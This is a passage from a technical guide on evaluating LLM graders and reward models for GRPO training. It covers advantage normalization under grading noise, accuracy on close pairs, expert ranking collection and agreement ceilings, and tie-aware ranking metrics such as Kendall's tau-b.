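With grading noise of τ = 0.05, noise makes up 6% of the variance in a group whose true quality has a standard deviation of 0.2, but 99% in a group where that standard deviation is only 0.005. If advantages aren't divided by each group's standard deviation, they are typically about 0.21 in the first group and 0.05 in the second, so the second group has about a quarter of the influence. With division, the two groups count equally.

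A single wrong verdict can have the same effect. Suppose all eight responses deserve full marks, but the grader wrongly decides that one misses a criterion worth 2% of the total. Division changes that response's advantage from −0.0175 to −2.65 and gives the other seven +0.38. The numbers after division would be the same if the criterion were worth 50%.

Li and colleagues tested the effect by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, with eight responses to each. The scores came from a reward model rather than a rubric grader. They ran the comparison for plain GRPO and for two variants that also reward responses for differing from the others in the group, either in wording or in meaning. GPT-4o judged the trained models' answers on two benchmarks, and the figures are win rates.

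| Training reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 with division | AlpacaEval 2.0 without | Arena-Hard creative writing with division | Arena-Hard creative writing without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only (GRPO) | 48.7% | 52.6% | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Quality and varied wording | 48.5% | 53.8% | 65.3% | 71.9% |
| Quality and varied meaning | 51.6% | 55.2% | 69.7% | 68.8% |

The AlpacaEval figures include a correction for length. Leaving out the division helped in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, the score dropped by 0.9 points, well within the margin of error of about ±3 points. On mathematics problems, where a program marks each answer right or wrong without error, the division made little difference, as the derivation predicts, because with τ = 0 there is no noise to enlarge.

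Leaving out the division has its own cost, which is that groups of similar responses then have little effect on the policy. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, a study of models trained to act over several steps, give an upper limit for the undivided case:

|g(x)| ≤ √Var(R | x) · C

Here g(x) is the part of the policy's update that comes from the rewards for prompt x, Var(R | x) is the variance of those rewards within the group, and C depends on how strongly the policy's parameters affect the probabilities of its responses. The limit follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which an average of products is at most the product of the two factors' root-mean-square sizes. One factor is the advantages, whose root-mean-square size, if they are not divided, is the standard deviation of the rewards. If the rewards in a group are close, g(x) must be small. The penalty for drifting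 from the reference copy does not shrink with g(x), so it makes up more of what the policy learns from that prompt. Dividing the advantages by the standard deviation sets their root-mean-square size to 1, which removes the limit.

Wang and colleagues sorted prompts for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, by the variance of their rewards. They trained four copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, each on one quarter of the prompts. The success rates were 21.1% for the quarter with the highest variance, 19.5% for the next, and 10.7% and 11.0% for the two lowest. The game supplied these rewards, so high variance reflected real differences between attempts. A noisy grader also produces variance, even when the attempts are equally good. When Wang and colleagues made another game, FrozenLake, more random, selecting prompts by variance stopped helping at the highest levels.

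Their results also count against dropping the division everywhere. On FrozenLake, ordinary GRPO had a success rate of 70.9%, compared with 23.2% for Dr. GRPO. On the other three tasks, the two methods were within a point of each other. Dr. GRPO changes more than the division, so the comparison doesn't isolate the division's effect, but Li and colleagues' gains may not carry over to other kinds of reward. When a group's scores are close, dividing gives their noise full weight, while not dividing gives their signal little weight. Neither method can recover an order that the grader failed to detect.

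### Accuracy by the size of the difference

If small differences make responses hard to order, accuracy should fall as responses get closer, and developers saw this before GRPO existed. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained reward models on human comparisons and reported their accuracy separately for four strengths of preference, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Accuracy fell at each step as the two responses became more similar. Reward model error doesn't explain all of the decline, since people also agree less with one another about close pairs, and experts agree less as outputs improve.

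Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) used a similar four-step scale in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*. GPT-4 labeled how much better the preferred response was in a sample of pairs. Its labels were spread well across the scale, but a reward model's score gaps clustered around zero. The two scales are not directly comparable, but the clustering suggests that the reward model gave almost the same score to even some clearly different responses.

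A more recent experiment by Pukdee and colleagues isolates the effect of the gap between scores. They invented true scores for 16 items and trained small networks on simulated comparisons between them. In one condition, the comparisons followed the original scores. In the other, they followed scores with the same order but even spacing, which widened the narrowest gaps. The networks learned the order more accurately from the evenly spaced scores, especially when they had few comparisons, and improved most on the pairs whose original scores were closest.

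In tests on real data, Pukdee and colleagues found that accuracy depended on more than gap size. They trained reward models on four preference datasets and tested them all on the same pairs. The model trained on the SHP dataset had a smaller average score gap than the one trained on HH-RLHF (8.8 versus 10.8) but was more accurate (78% versus 74%). They attribute the higher accuracy to SHP's better coverage of the kinds of comparison in the test.

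Graders also differ more on close cases than on clear ones. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 96.5% across 60 combinations of model, prompt and other settings. Switching models changed accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on average, but by 12.7 points on ambiguous items. A developer who tested only on clear cases could wrongly conclude that the choice of grader hardly matters.

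### Small in wording, large in consequence

One could object that responses this close don't need to be in order. If two responses are almost equally good, training on the worse one costs almost nothing. Within the model of constant noise, this is correct. The expected loss from a pair is the gap multiplied by the chance of getting the order wrong:

expected loss = Δ · (1 − Φ(Δ / (σ√2)))

When the gap is 0.1σ, the grader picks almost at random, but the loss is only 0.05σ. The loss peaks at 0.24σ when the gap is slightly larger than σ, then falls for wider gaps because the grader rarely gets them wrong. Independent errors on near-identical responses also tend to cancel over thousands of prompts. A developer can reasonably ignore a grader's inability to choose between two good phrasings of the same advice.

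The objection fails when two responses look almost the same but one is much worse. "Take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" differ by one character, and the second could kill someone. An expert would score two answers that differ only in that dose far apart, but a grader may give them similar or equal scores because nearly all the text is identical. The formula for the expected loss does not cover this case because it assumes that, apart from noise, the gap in scores is as wide as the gap in quality.

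Chen, Maiga and colleagues tested graders on such pairs in *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026). They took reference answers to HealthBench questions and had GPT-4.1 make one clinically meaningful change to each. The change might drop a warning sign, remove a contraindication (a reason not to use a treatment), alter how urgently the patient should seek care, or add reassurance the facts did not support. GPT-4.1 then compared each altered answer with the original six times, three in each order, and they used the majority verdict.

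| Rubric given to the grader | Original scored higher | Tie | Altered answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 78.7% | 2.8% |
| One general rubric for all questions | 27.8% | 70.4% | 1.8% |
| Rubric written by GPT-4o for the question | 30.4% | 68.6% | 1.0% |
| Rubric built from retrieved medical sources | 38.2% | 61.8% | 0% |

The grader almost never rated the altered answer above the original, but it usually rated the two equal. Without a rubric, GPT-4.1 failed to penalize about four in five of the errors, even though it had introduced them itself. Rubrics written for the individual question helped, presumably because some of their criteria covered the detail that had changed. Even with the best rubric, more than 60% of the pairs tied.

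When a grader ties two such answers, GRPO gives them the same advantage. If the rest of the group scores lower, GRPO makes both more likely and reinforces the answer without the warning as much as the one with it.

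## Collecting expert rankings to test against

To test a grader's rankings, a developer needs groups of responses that experts have already ranked. Public collections of expert judgments often mix responses from several models, and these are easier to rank than the responses in a GRPO group. So a developer who wants to know how a grader will behave in training usually has to collect new expert rankings.

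### Prompts from the training set

A public benchmark is the easiest source of prompts because it already includes reference judgments. Drawing prompts at random from the training set takes expert time, but it tests the grader on the material it will score. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models with 13 different reward models and checked whether a reward model's ranking accuracy predicted how much the language model improved. Accuracy on examples from the training set predicted the improvement much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark.

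Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, had already found this limit in their own benchmark, which draws most of its responses from 20 models. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the results of best-of-n selection. For reinforcement learning, they trained the same policy separately with 17 of the reward models. The benchmark identified the poor ones, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results, which suggests that a benchmark of this kind can rule out a bad grader but can't choose among decent ones. Some of the top scorers did little to improve the policy, mainly when they had been trained from a different starting model than the policy.

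### Whole groups from one policy

For each prompt, the developer samples a group of responses from the policy about to enter training, using the same instructions, length limit, group size and temperature (the setting that controls randomness) as in training. Mixing in responses from stronger and weaker models would make the differences clearer to experts but inflate the grader's result, as deliberately unhelpful responses did in Landesberg's audit.

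*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) collected expert marks for more than 1,300 proofs of 272 university-level problems, with one proof per problem from each of five models. In combinatorics, 72.7% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs passed, compared with 9.1% of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's. A grader could correctly order many pairs of proofs from these two models just by recognizing which model wrote each one. Having proofs from several models is useful for studying how lenient graders are toward each model, but it provides little evidence of whether a grader can rank eight proofs from one model as experts do.

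There is also a theoretical reason to use the policy's own responses. Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified kind of policy, that a wrong reward has a negligible effect on training if the policy almost never produces the response in question. (In their experiments, though, giving less weight to improbable responses did not consistently improve the predictions.)

Sampling a whole group of responses per prompt takes more work than sampling two, but the sign of an advantage depends on the group mean, and whether either response is above that mean can't be determined from a single pair. The policy also changes during training, so a cautious developer repeats a smaller version of the test on responses from a later checkpoint.

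### Close pairs and easy pairs

Pairs that experts find hard to separate should stay in the test set, even though they lower everyone's agreement, because the grader will have to score such pairs in training.

In *TripScore*, Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) built an evaluator for travel plans and tested it on 1,468 pairs of plans, each judged by three travel experts from a pool of 203. Automatic checks first removed plans with faults such as a visit outside opening hours, so the experts compared only workable plans. This removed the easy pairs, but Qu and colleagues then measured accuracy only on pairs with a clear majority winner, which also excluded many of the closest pairs.

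Results should be reported separately for close and easy pairs, and the experts' judgments should decide which pairs are close. If the developer sorted pairs by the gap between the grader's scores, the grader's mistakes would put pairs in the wrong class. The developer can instead average two experts' marks for each response and sort pairs by the gap between those averages, ideally with a third expert's verdict as the reference for testing the grader.

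A few artificial pairs help to interpret the results, but identical texts alone may not show whether answer order affects a grader's choice. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) used pairs of identical texts, pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements, and pairs of answers that differed by one to five requirements. Llama-3.1-8B called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical, non-blank texts. On the 60 pairs that were equally good but worded differently, it always picked a winner, and in 58 of them its choice depended on which answer came first.

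Easy pairs also help check the experts. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that careful and careless annotators give statistically similar answers when most comparisons are close calls, so it takes many audited samples to tell them apart. A few obvious pairs reveal much sooner that someone isn't reading the responses.

### How experts state an order

A group of n responses contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the work grows quickly if experts judge them all.

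| Format | Work for 8 responses | Work for 16 responses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks on a scale | 8 marks | 16 marks | Order with ties, plus spacing |
| Every pair | 28 choices | 120 choices | Order, including any contradictions |
| Best and worst of the group | 2 choices, settling 13 of 28 pairs | 2 choices, settling 29 of 120 pairs | The two ends of the order |
| Full ranking | Up to 16 or more comparisons | Up to 45 or more comparisons | Complete order, no spacing |

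The figures for full ranking come from counting possible orders. Eight responses can be ordered in 40,320 ways. In the worst case, a comparison rules out no more than half of the remaining orders, so no sorting method can guarantee a full ranking in fewer than 16 comparisons.

Marks are the cheapest format and the only one that directly shows how far apart the experts place the responses, which affects GRPO's advantages. They work least well at the top of the scale. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), pairs of annotators marked responses from 1 to 5 using a rubric and a reference answer. They gave the same mark 52.2% of the time and differed by one point 30.7% of the time. Agreement was highest for the lowest mark and fell steadily toward the highest, where most of a good policy's responses belong. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk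 Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026), 16 managers marked AI-written business decisions on the same kind of scale. The average mark was 4.58, which leaves very little room to rank them.

Rating responses one at a time can also produce a different order from comparing them. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) describes responses whose ratings and rankings conflicted. Annotators who ranked responses wrote longer explanations, with more detail on how the responses differed.

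Pairwise choices reveal those differences. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* that pairwise grading is of limited use when there is no second response or when the task needs a finer scale. Only the second limitation applies here, because a GRPO group always has a second response.

Experts also need the option of calling a tie, since otherwise they have to choose at random between equally good responses. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of AI agents for caregiving, a grader disagreed with the human majority on 75 of 400 pairs. In 51 of those pairs, people had called a tie and the grader had called a narrow win or loss. In the other 24, the grader preferred the opposite response. Without a tie option, the grader would probably have seemed to prefer the opposite response in about half of the 51 ties as well.

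Experts differ in how readily they call a tie, so the instructions should define one, for example as a pair where the expert wouldn't mind which response the user received. The results also depend heavily on how developers count ties. *MindTailor* (2026) cites earlier work in which people agreed with one another about 63% of the time when ties were included and 81% when they were excluded.

In best–worst scaling, an expert picks only the best and worst items in a small set, usually of four. If A is best and D is worst, only the order of B and C is unknown, so two choices settle five of the six pairs. An item's score is the number of times it was picked as best minus the number of times it was picked as worst, divided by the number of times it appeared. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, found that three best–worst annotations per term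 were as reliable as ten ratings per term for measuring the sentiment of short terms.

Best–worst scaling may not save experts work when responses are long. With the 1.5 sets per item that Kiritchenko and Mohammad used, eight responses need 12 sets of four. Reading a term takes a second, but reading a medical answer may take an expert several minutes. In *Baby Bear*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that repeated rounds of best–worst scaling gave robust rankings but were too expensive for large tasks. Asking once for the best and worst of all eight responses takes less time and suits a test of best-of-n selection, but it leaves more than half the pairs unranked.

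A full ranking orders every pair of responses, but it can't show circular preferences. If an expert prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the three responses are probably about equal in quality. For GRPO, a sensible compromise is to have each expert read the whole group, score every response on a fine scale, and then directly compare the responses with equal or neighboring scores.

### From partial comparisons to an order

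When experts compare only some of the pairs, a statistical model can fill in the rest. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) describes the two most common ones. The older is Louis Thurstone's, from 1927. It assumes that a response's perceived quality varies normally around a true value q each time someone judges it. The probability that response i beats response j is then

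P(i beats j) = Φ((q_i − q_j) / (σ√2))

which is the formula given earlier for a noisy grader, applied to people. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's model, from 1952, has a slightly different curve and is easier to calculate with:

P(i beats j) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j))

If s_i is the score of response i, the odds that i beats j are e^(s_i − s_j), so odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. Suppose experts prefer A to B three times out of four, and B to C equally often. Each preference has odds of 3 to 1, so the odds of A over C are 9 to 1, or 90%, even though no expert compared A with C directly. Thurstone's model gives 91%. With more data, a program searches for the scores that make the experts' choices most probable. Extended versions of the model handle ties, and a rougher solution is to count each tie as half a win for each response.

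Both models need some disagreement. If a response wins every comparison, raising its score always improves the fit, so the score grows without limit. Lester Ford gave the exact condition for the Bradley–Terry model in 1957: for every way of dividing the responses into two groups, at least one response in each group must have been preferred to a response in the other. This condition often fails when there are few comparisons per prompt, and the usual remedy is to add a small penalty on extreme scores. With eight responses, a developer can save work by putting each one in four comparisons, which takes 16 pairs instead of 28, as long as the comparisons link all the responses.

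Adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged, so scores for different prompts have no common zero. This is harmless for GRPO, which subtracts the group mean. The gaps between scores reflect how consistently experts prefer one response, not how much better it is. If every expert notices a misspelled drug name in one comparison and a tenfold overdose in another, the two faults produce equally large gaps. Testing whether a grader spaces its scores correctly therefore requires marks from experts as well as rankings.

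### Who judges, and what they see

Experts should judge only subjects they know. Qu and colleagues assigned travel experts to familiar destinations, and Gonzalez and colleagues matched 48 mathematicians and computer scientists to problems in the fields where they publish. Lay raters can miss important faults. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied AI replies to people in distress, including whether a reply endorsed the person's interpretation of events. A majority vote of lay raters caught only 60% of the endorsements that both clinically trained annotators had found.

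The same expert should judge every response in a group. If a strict expert marks half of them and a lenient one marks the rest, the difference in strictness affects the ranking. When one expert marks all eight, their strictness applies equally to each response and doesn't change the order.

The experts should not know where a response came from. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), annotators compared 150 pairs of responses without knowing which response came from the model before training and which came from the same model afterward. If all the responses come from a single policy, there are no model names to hide, but the developer still has to hide the grader's scores and verdicts. Each expert should also see the responses in a new random order, so that any preference for the first or last one averages out.

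Expert rankings made with the rubric test whether the grader applies it correctly, while rankings made without it test whether the grader's scores match what experts value, including anything the rubric omits. A developer can test both by having experts rank the responses before they see the rubric, then judge each response on the individual criteria.

Experts and graders may both favor longer responses, so the test needs to control for length. Trimming the responses would make them unlike those in training, so it is better to report agreement separately for pairs of similar length and to compare the grader with a rule that always picks the longer response. If that rule matches experts on 62% of pairs and the grader matches them on 65%, the grader adds very little beyond the rule.

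In QEDBench, two experts graded each problem independently wherever possible, and a third settled their disagreements. The experts chose from six marks (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1), justified each one in writing and showed where the errors were. A complete proof earned full credit even if it took a different route from the reference solution. The work took more than 1,000 hours, or about 45 minutes per proof.

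The scale would be too coarse near the top for ranking one model's responses. Gemini 3.0 Pro received 0.9 or 1 on 86.4% of its proofs, so at least 37% of random pairs of them would tie. A developer who copies the design would need to keep the two original marks after the third expert rules, because the next calculation depends on them.

### The expert ceiling

Since experts disagree with one another, even a perfect grader can't always agree with them. Suppose each pair has a true order, and two experts each match it with probability a, independently of one another. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

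agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for a gives

a = (1 + √(2 · agreement − 1)) / 2

Experts who agree on 70% of pairs are therefore each right about 82% of the time. A perfect grader would match a single expert on about 82% of pairs, which is the expert ceiling. A grader that matches a single expert on 70% of pairs is as accurate as an expert but is still below the ceiling.

If the grader's errors are also independent of the experts', its true accuracy is ½ + (m − ½)/(2a − 1), where m is the fraction of pairs on which it matches one expert. The last column of the table applies this formula to a grader that matches one expert on 65% of pairs.

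| Experts agree with each other | Ceiling | Grader's true accuracy if it matches one expert 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 84% |
| 70% | 82% | 74% |
| 80% | 89% | 69% |
| 90% | 95% | 67% |

A 65% agreement rate with experts can come from a good grader on a task where experts often disagree, or from a mediocre grader on a task where they mostly agree. A grader can also agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), which had experts compare AI-written research reports, the grader agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 58% of the time. The formula gives a maximum of 70% for the grader, so 68% is possible, but the result rests on only ten pairs of reports.

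The ceiling is higher when the reference combines several experts. If each is right 82% of the time, a majority of three is right about 91% of the time. TripScore applies a single-expert ceiling to majority votes. Its experts agreed on 71.69% of pairs, from which Qu and colleagues derived a ceiling of 83.9%, using a version of the formula with three possible answers. They used that ceiling to adjust their evaluator's 60.29% agreement with majority votes up to a true accuracy of about 68.9%. But majority votes are more accurate than single experts. With the two-answer formula and independent errors, the majority would be right about 92% of the time and the evaluator about 62%.

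The 16 managers' marks had a mean correlation of 0.158 with one another, while the grader's marks correlated at 0.715 with the managers' average. These figures aren't comparable, because averaging removes much of the individual noise. The fair benchmark is the correlation between one manager's marks and the average of the other 15, which would be roughly 0.34. The grader's correlation is still higher, but by a smaller margin.

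The derivation assumes that all pairs are equally hard, and it overestimates the ceiling when they aren't. Suppose experts are always right on half the pairs and guess on the other half. They agree 75% of the time. The formula converts that to an accuracy of 85%, but their real accuracy is 75%. Calculating the ceiling separately for close and easy pairs reduces the error.

A shared bias does more damage. Suppose both experts wrongly prefer the more confident response on 20% of pairs, and are independently right 82% of the time on the rest. They now agree on 76% of pairs, and the formula gives each an accuracy of 86%, when the true figure is 66%. A perfect grader would match an expert only 66% of the time and look worse than the experts, while a grader with the same bias would look better than it is. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that people's overall scores for responses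 give too little weight to factual mistakes, which is a plausible source of shared errors. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves a limit that holds even when experts share errors. For a large panel, average accuracy can't exceed the square root of average agreement, so experts who agree 70% of the time are right at most 84% of the time, and possibly much less often.

The derivation fails altogether when experts value different things. If one doctor prefers brief answers and another prefers thorough ones, neither is making an error, and there is no single true order to recover. Asking experts to judge some pairs again a few weeks later helps detect this. Experts who agree with their own earlier choices but not with each other probably differ in their values. Collecting more judgments won't settle whose order the policy should learn, so the developer must decide.

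Graders also seem to agree with people less on matters of taste. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), graders agreed with individual people 88% as much as people agreed with each other on task quality, but only 58% and 66% as much on two more subjective rubrics.

### How many pairs

For n independent pairs and an agreement rate of p, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 400 pairs and 65% agreement, the margin of error is 4.7 percentage points either way. Halving it takes four times as many pairs. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that a panel of graders matched the expert majority 69.2% of the time, give or take 9.4 points, on 100 samples with three experts each. The ten pairs of research reports gave a range of 54% to 80%.

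Pairs from the same prompt are not independent, because one error in interpreting the prompt may cause a grader to get many of them wrong. If experts judge all 28 pairs in each group of eight responses, 400 pairs cover only about 14 prompts. Even a correlation of 0.1 between results on the same prompt multiplies the variance by 1 + 27 × 0.1 = 3.7 and widens the margin of error to 9 points. With four pairs from each of 100 prompts, the margin is 5.3 points. The developer can still sample whole groups and have experts mark every response, then collect the more expensive pairwise comparisons for only a few pairs per prompt. To calculate the margin from the data, the developer should resample whole prompts rather than single pairs.

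The sample needs enough close pairs to analyze separately. If a quarter of 400 pairs are close, the margin of error for those pairs is nearly 10 points. Comparing two graders takes fewer pairs than these figures suggest, provided both score the same ones. If exactly one of the two graders is right on 20% of 400 independent pairs, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 4.4 points, compared with 6.6 points if each grader scored a separate set of 400.

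Two experts who each judge 400 pairs, at five minutes per pair, need about 67 hours in total. With only 100 pairs, a developer can still distinguish a grader that agrees with the experts 65% of the time from random guessing, but not from a grader that agrees 72% of the time.

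## Measuring how well the grader's order matches

Graders often give tied scores, and the usual measures of ranking treat ties differently. A grader can therefore do well on one measure and poorly on another with the same responses and expert rankings.

### One group by hand

Suppose experts rank five responses to a prompt from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and a grader scores them 9, 9, 8, 9 and 7 in that order. Of the ten possible pairs, the grader orders six as the experts do and ties three, because responses 1, 2 and 4 all score 9. It gets one pair wrong by placing response 4 above response 3.

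| Measure | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pair agreement, ties dropped | When the grader separates two responses, how often is it right? | 6/7 = 86% |
| Pair agreement, ties counted as half | How often would it be right if a coin flip settled each tie? | 7.5/10 = 75% |
| Pair agreement, ties counted as errors | For what share of pairs does it supply the right order? | 6/10 = 60% |
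| Kendall's τ-b | How well does the whole order match, on a scale from −1 to 1? | 0.60 |
| Top-choice accuracy | How often does it pick the best response? | 1/3 = 33% |
| Advantage-sign agreement | How often does training push a response in the right direction? | 60% or 80%, depending on the experts' marks |
| Tie rate | What share of pairs does it fail to separate? | 3/10 = 30% |
| All scores equal | Does the group give training nothing to learn from? | No |

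Dropping ties rewards a grader for tying the hard pairs, since only the easy ones then count. Counting ties as errors rewards a grader for breaking ties, even by adding random noise to its scores. If the developer broke the three ties in the example at random, about half would match the experts' order, and the expected agreement would rise from 60% to 75%.

*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) reports a real example of this from the WMT translation contest's ranking of metrics. One metric, MaTESe, tied 72% of the pairs of English–German translations. It scored −0.459 on a correlation that counted its ties as errors, and breaking the ties at random raised the score to about 0.15.

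Counting ties as half avoids both problems, because breaking ties at random doesn't change the expected result. This gives the best single figure for comparing graders with different tie rates, but the developer should report the tie rate with it. In Landesberg's main audit, the grader agreed with the reference on 67.6% of pairs with ties dropped and 55.2% with ties counted as half. Counting ties as errors would give roughly 23%.

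### Kendall's τ-b

Maurice Kendall introduced his τ in 1938 and added a correction for ties in 1945. The corrected version, τ-b, is

τ-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T_g) · (C + D + T_e))

Here C is the number of pairs that the grader and the experts order the same way, and D is the number they order in opposite ways. T_g counts the pairs that only the grader ties, and T_e those that only the experts tie. Pairs that both tie do not appear in the formula. In the example, C is 6, D is 1, T_g is 3 and T_e is 0, so

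τ-b = (6 − 1) / √(10 · 7) ≈ 0.60

A value of 1 means the two orders match exactly, including ties, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. A random order gives 0 on average.

When the experts have no ties, τ-b can be computed from the two pair agreement rates. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 puts it on a scale from −1 to 1, so the 75% becomes 0.50 and the 86% becomes 0.71. τ-b is the geometric mean of these two values, 0.60. It therefore penalizes ties, but less than counting them as half does.

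A paper that reports only "Kendall's τ" doesn't specify how it handles ties. WMT used four versions of τ between 2010 and 2022, and different versions can rank the same metric very differently. On the 2022 English–German data, a metric based on GPT-4 ranked first of 18 by τ-b and fifteenth by the version that counts a metric's ties as errors.

### The top choice

Top-choice accuracy is the share of prompts on which the grader gives its highest score to the response the experts consider best. If several responses tie for the highest score, the developer should credit the grader with the chance that a random pick among them is the experts' choice. In the example, three responses tie and one of them is the experts' choice, so the credit is one third.

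Software can easily mishandle ties. Many programs return the first of several responses tied for the highest score, so if the developer has stored the responses in the experts' order, the program picks response 1 and reports 100%. Shuffling the responses before the calculation prevents this.

Top-choice accuracy counts every wrong pick equally, even though the second-best response is usually almost as good as the best. Recovery is the share of the possible gain over random choice that the grader achieves. It accounts for how much worse a wrong pick is, but it requires expert marks as well as ranks. Both measures suit best-of-n selection, but they give little information about how the grader ranks the lower part of a group, which also matters in GRPO.

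Ties harm the choice of the top response more than they harm pair agreement. In a simulation by Landesberg, replacing a continuous scale with a five-value scale lowered pair agreement from 61.8% to 58.9%, with ties counted as half, and lowered recovery from 57.6% to 40.8%.

### The sign of the advantage

Without training a model, the developer can also check whether training would push each response in the right direction, which the measures so far don't show. They calculate the advantages in each group twice, once from the experts' marks and once from the grader's scores, and count how often the signs agree.

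In the five-response example, the grader's mean is 8.4. Responses 1, 2 and 4 each get an advantage of +0.75, response 3 gets −0.50 and response 5 gets −1.75. Whether these signs are right depends on the experts' marks, not just their ranks. If the experts' marks are 9, 8, 4, 3 and 1, their mean is 5, and only response 4 gets the wrong sign. If they give response 3 a mark of 7 instead of 4, the order stays the same, but the mean rises to 5.6 and response 3 is now above it, so responses 3 and 4 both get the wrong sign.

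Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, made this kind of calculation for 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems. Xin compared four rule-based programs that check a final answer against the known one, so the results measure agreement among the programs, not with experts. The strictest program required an exact text match, and the most flexible also accepted equivalent fractions and percentages. The advantages calculated from these two programs' scores had opposite signs for 0.18% of answers, and 0.83% of groups contained at least one such answer.

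Those figures seem to leave out advantages of zero. The strict program gave every answer the same mark in 67.0% of groups, compared with 64.8% for the flexible one. In at least 2.2% of groups, then, only the flexible program gave marks that a model could learn from, yet just 0.83% of groups are counted as containing a disagreement. Developers who report sign agreement should say how they treat zeros. A sensible rule is to leave out responses whose expert advantage is zero and, for the rest, to count a zero from the grader as half right.

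Sign agreement also gives every response equal weight, although a wrong sign on a response close to the mean does little harm. To account for the size of the advantages, we can multiply each response's two advantages together and average the products over the group. This average is exactly the correlation between the expert's and the grader's scores within that group. In the example, it is 0.74 when response 3 has a mark of 4 and 0.63 when it has a mark of 7.

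If quality and grading errors are normally distributed and the errors are independent, sign agreement follows from the within-prompt correlation r:

expected sign agreement = ½ + arcsin(r) / π

For r = 0.50 this gives 67%. The formula from Zheng and colleagues gives 73%, but only for a response one standard deviation from the mean, so 67% is the right figure to compare with a measured average. Under the same assumptions, pair agreement has the same expected value. A grader whose sign agreement is well below its pair agreement probably spaces its scores badly, even where it orders them correctly.

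### Ties that need no experts to count

The tie rate and the share of groups with all scores equal depend only on the grader's scores, so a developer can track both throughout training without collecting extra data.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* why both are needed. In their example, a grader gives six of eight responses 0.8 and the other two 0.6 and 0. Fifteen of the 28 pairs tie (54%), but the group still contributes to training because the scores are not all equal. GRPO gives each of the six tied responses an advantage of +0.47 and the worst response −2.56. The policy learns to avoid the worst response but does not learn which of the six is best.

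Zhang and colleagues also recorded both figures while training two small models on medical and scientific questions. Their graders judged each rubric criterion separately, giving an explanation and then a yes-or-no verdict. Over the first 80 training steps, the tie rate averaged between 26% and 38%, depending on the policy, the grader and the subject. The share of groups with all scores equal was between 3% and 8%.

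A high share of equal groups can come from the prompts rather than the grader. In Xin's data, the share was 65% to 67%, while the formula p^G + (1 − p)^G predicts 9% to 10% from the overall success rate p. Xin notes that prompts of varying difficulty could produce such a gap even with a perfect checker, because a small model gets every answer right on some problems and every answer wrong on others. It is more useful to compare the grader's share of equal groups with the experts' share. A low tie rate is also weak evidence that a grader is good, since one that gives random decimals almost never ties.

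### From one prompt to many

The developer should calculate each measure within each prompt, then average over the prompts. Pooling responses to different prompts would bring back the differences in difficulty that make overall agreement misleading. Pooling only pairs of responses to the same prompt avoids that problem, but gives more weight to prompts with more responses, or with fewer ties if ties are dropped. Weighting prompts equally is a reasonable match for GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation and so gives each group roughly equal influence, unless all its scores are equal.

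Averaging agreement over prompts can mislead when ties are dropped. Suppose a grader ties 27 of the 28 pairs for one prompt and gets the remaining pair right, which counts as 100% agreement. For a second prompt, it ties none and gets 20 of 28 right, or 71%. The average is 86%, with the single pair from the first prompt weighted as much as all 28 from the second. If ties count as half right, the prompts score 52% and 71%, and the average is 62%.

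τ-b has a related problem. If the grader gives every response in a group the same score, the formula becomes 0/0. Evaluation programs commonly leave such groups out, which lets a grader improve its average by tying whole groups that are hard to rank. Deutsch and colleagues demonstrated this with Metric-X, a strong metric that almost never ties. When they sorted its scores into a few wide bands, its average τ-b rose by a large margin because many of the hard groups dropped out.

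The same effect changed the order of two metrics on the 2022 data. MaTESe had an average τ-b of 0.281 and Metric-X had 0.270, but MaTESe's average covered only 773 source sentences, compared with 1,133 for Metric-X. On those 773 sentences, Metric-X averaged 0.296.

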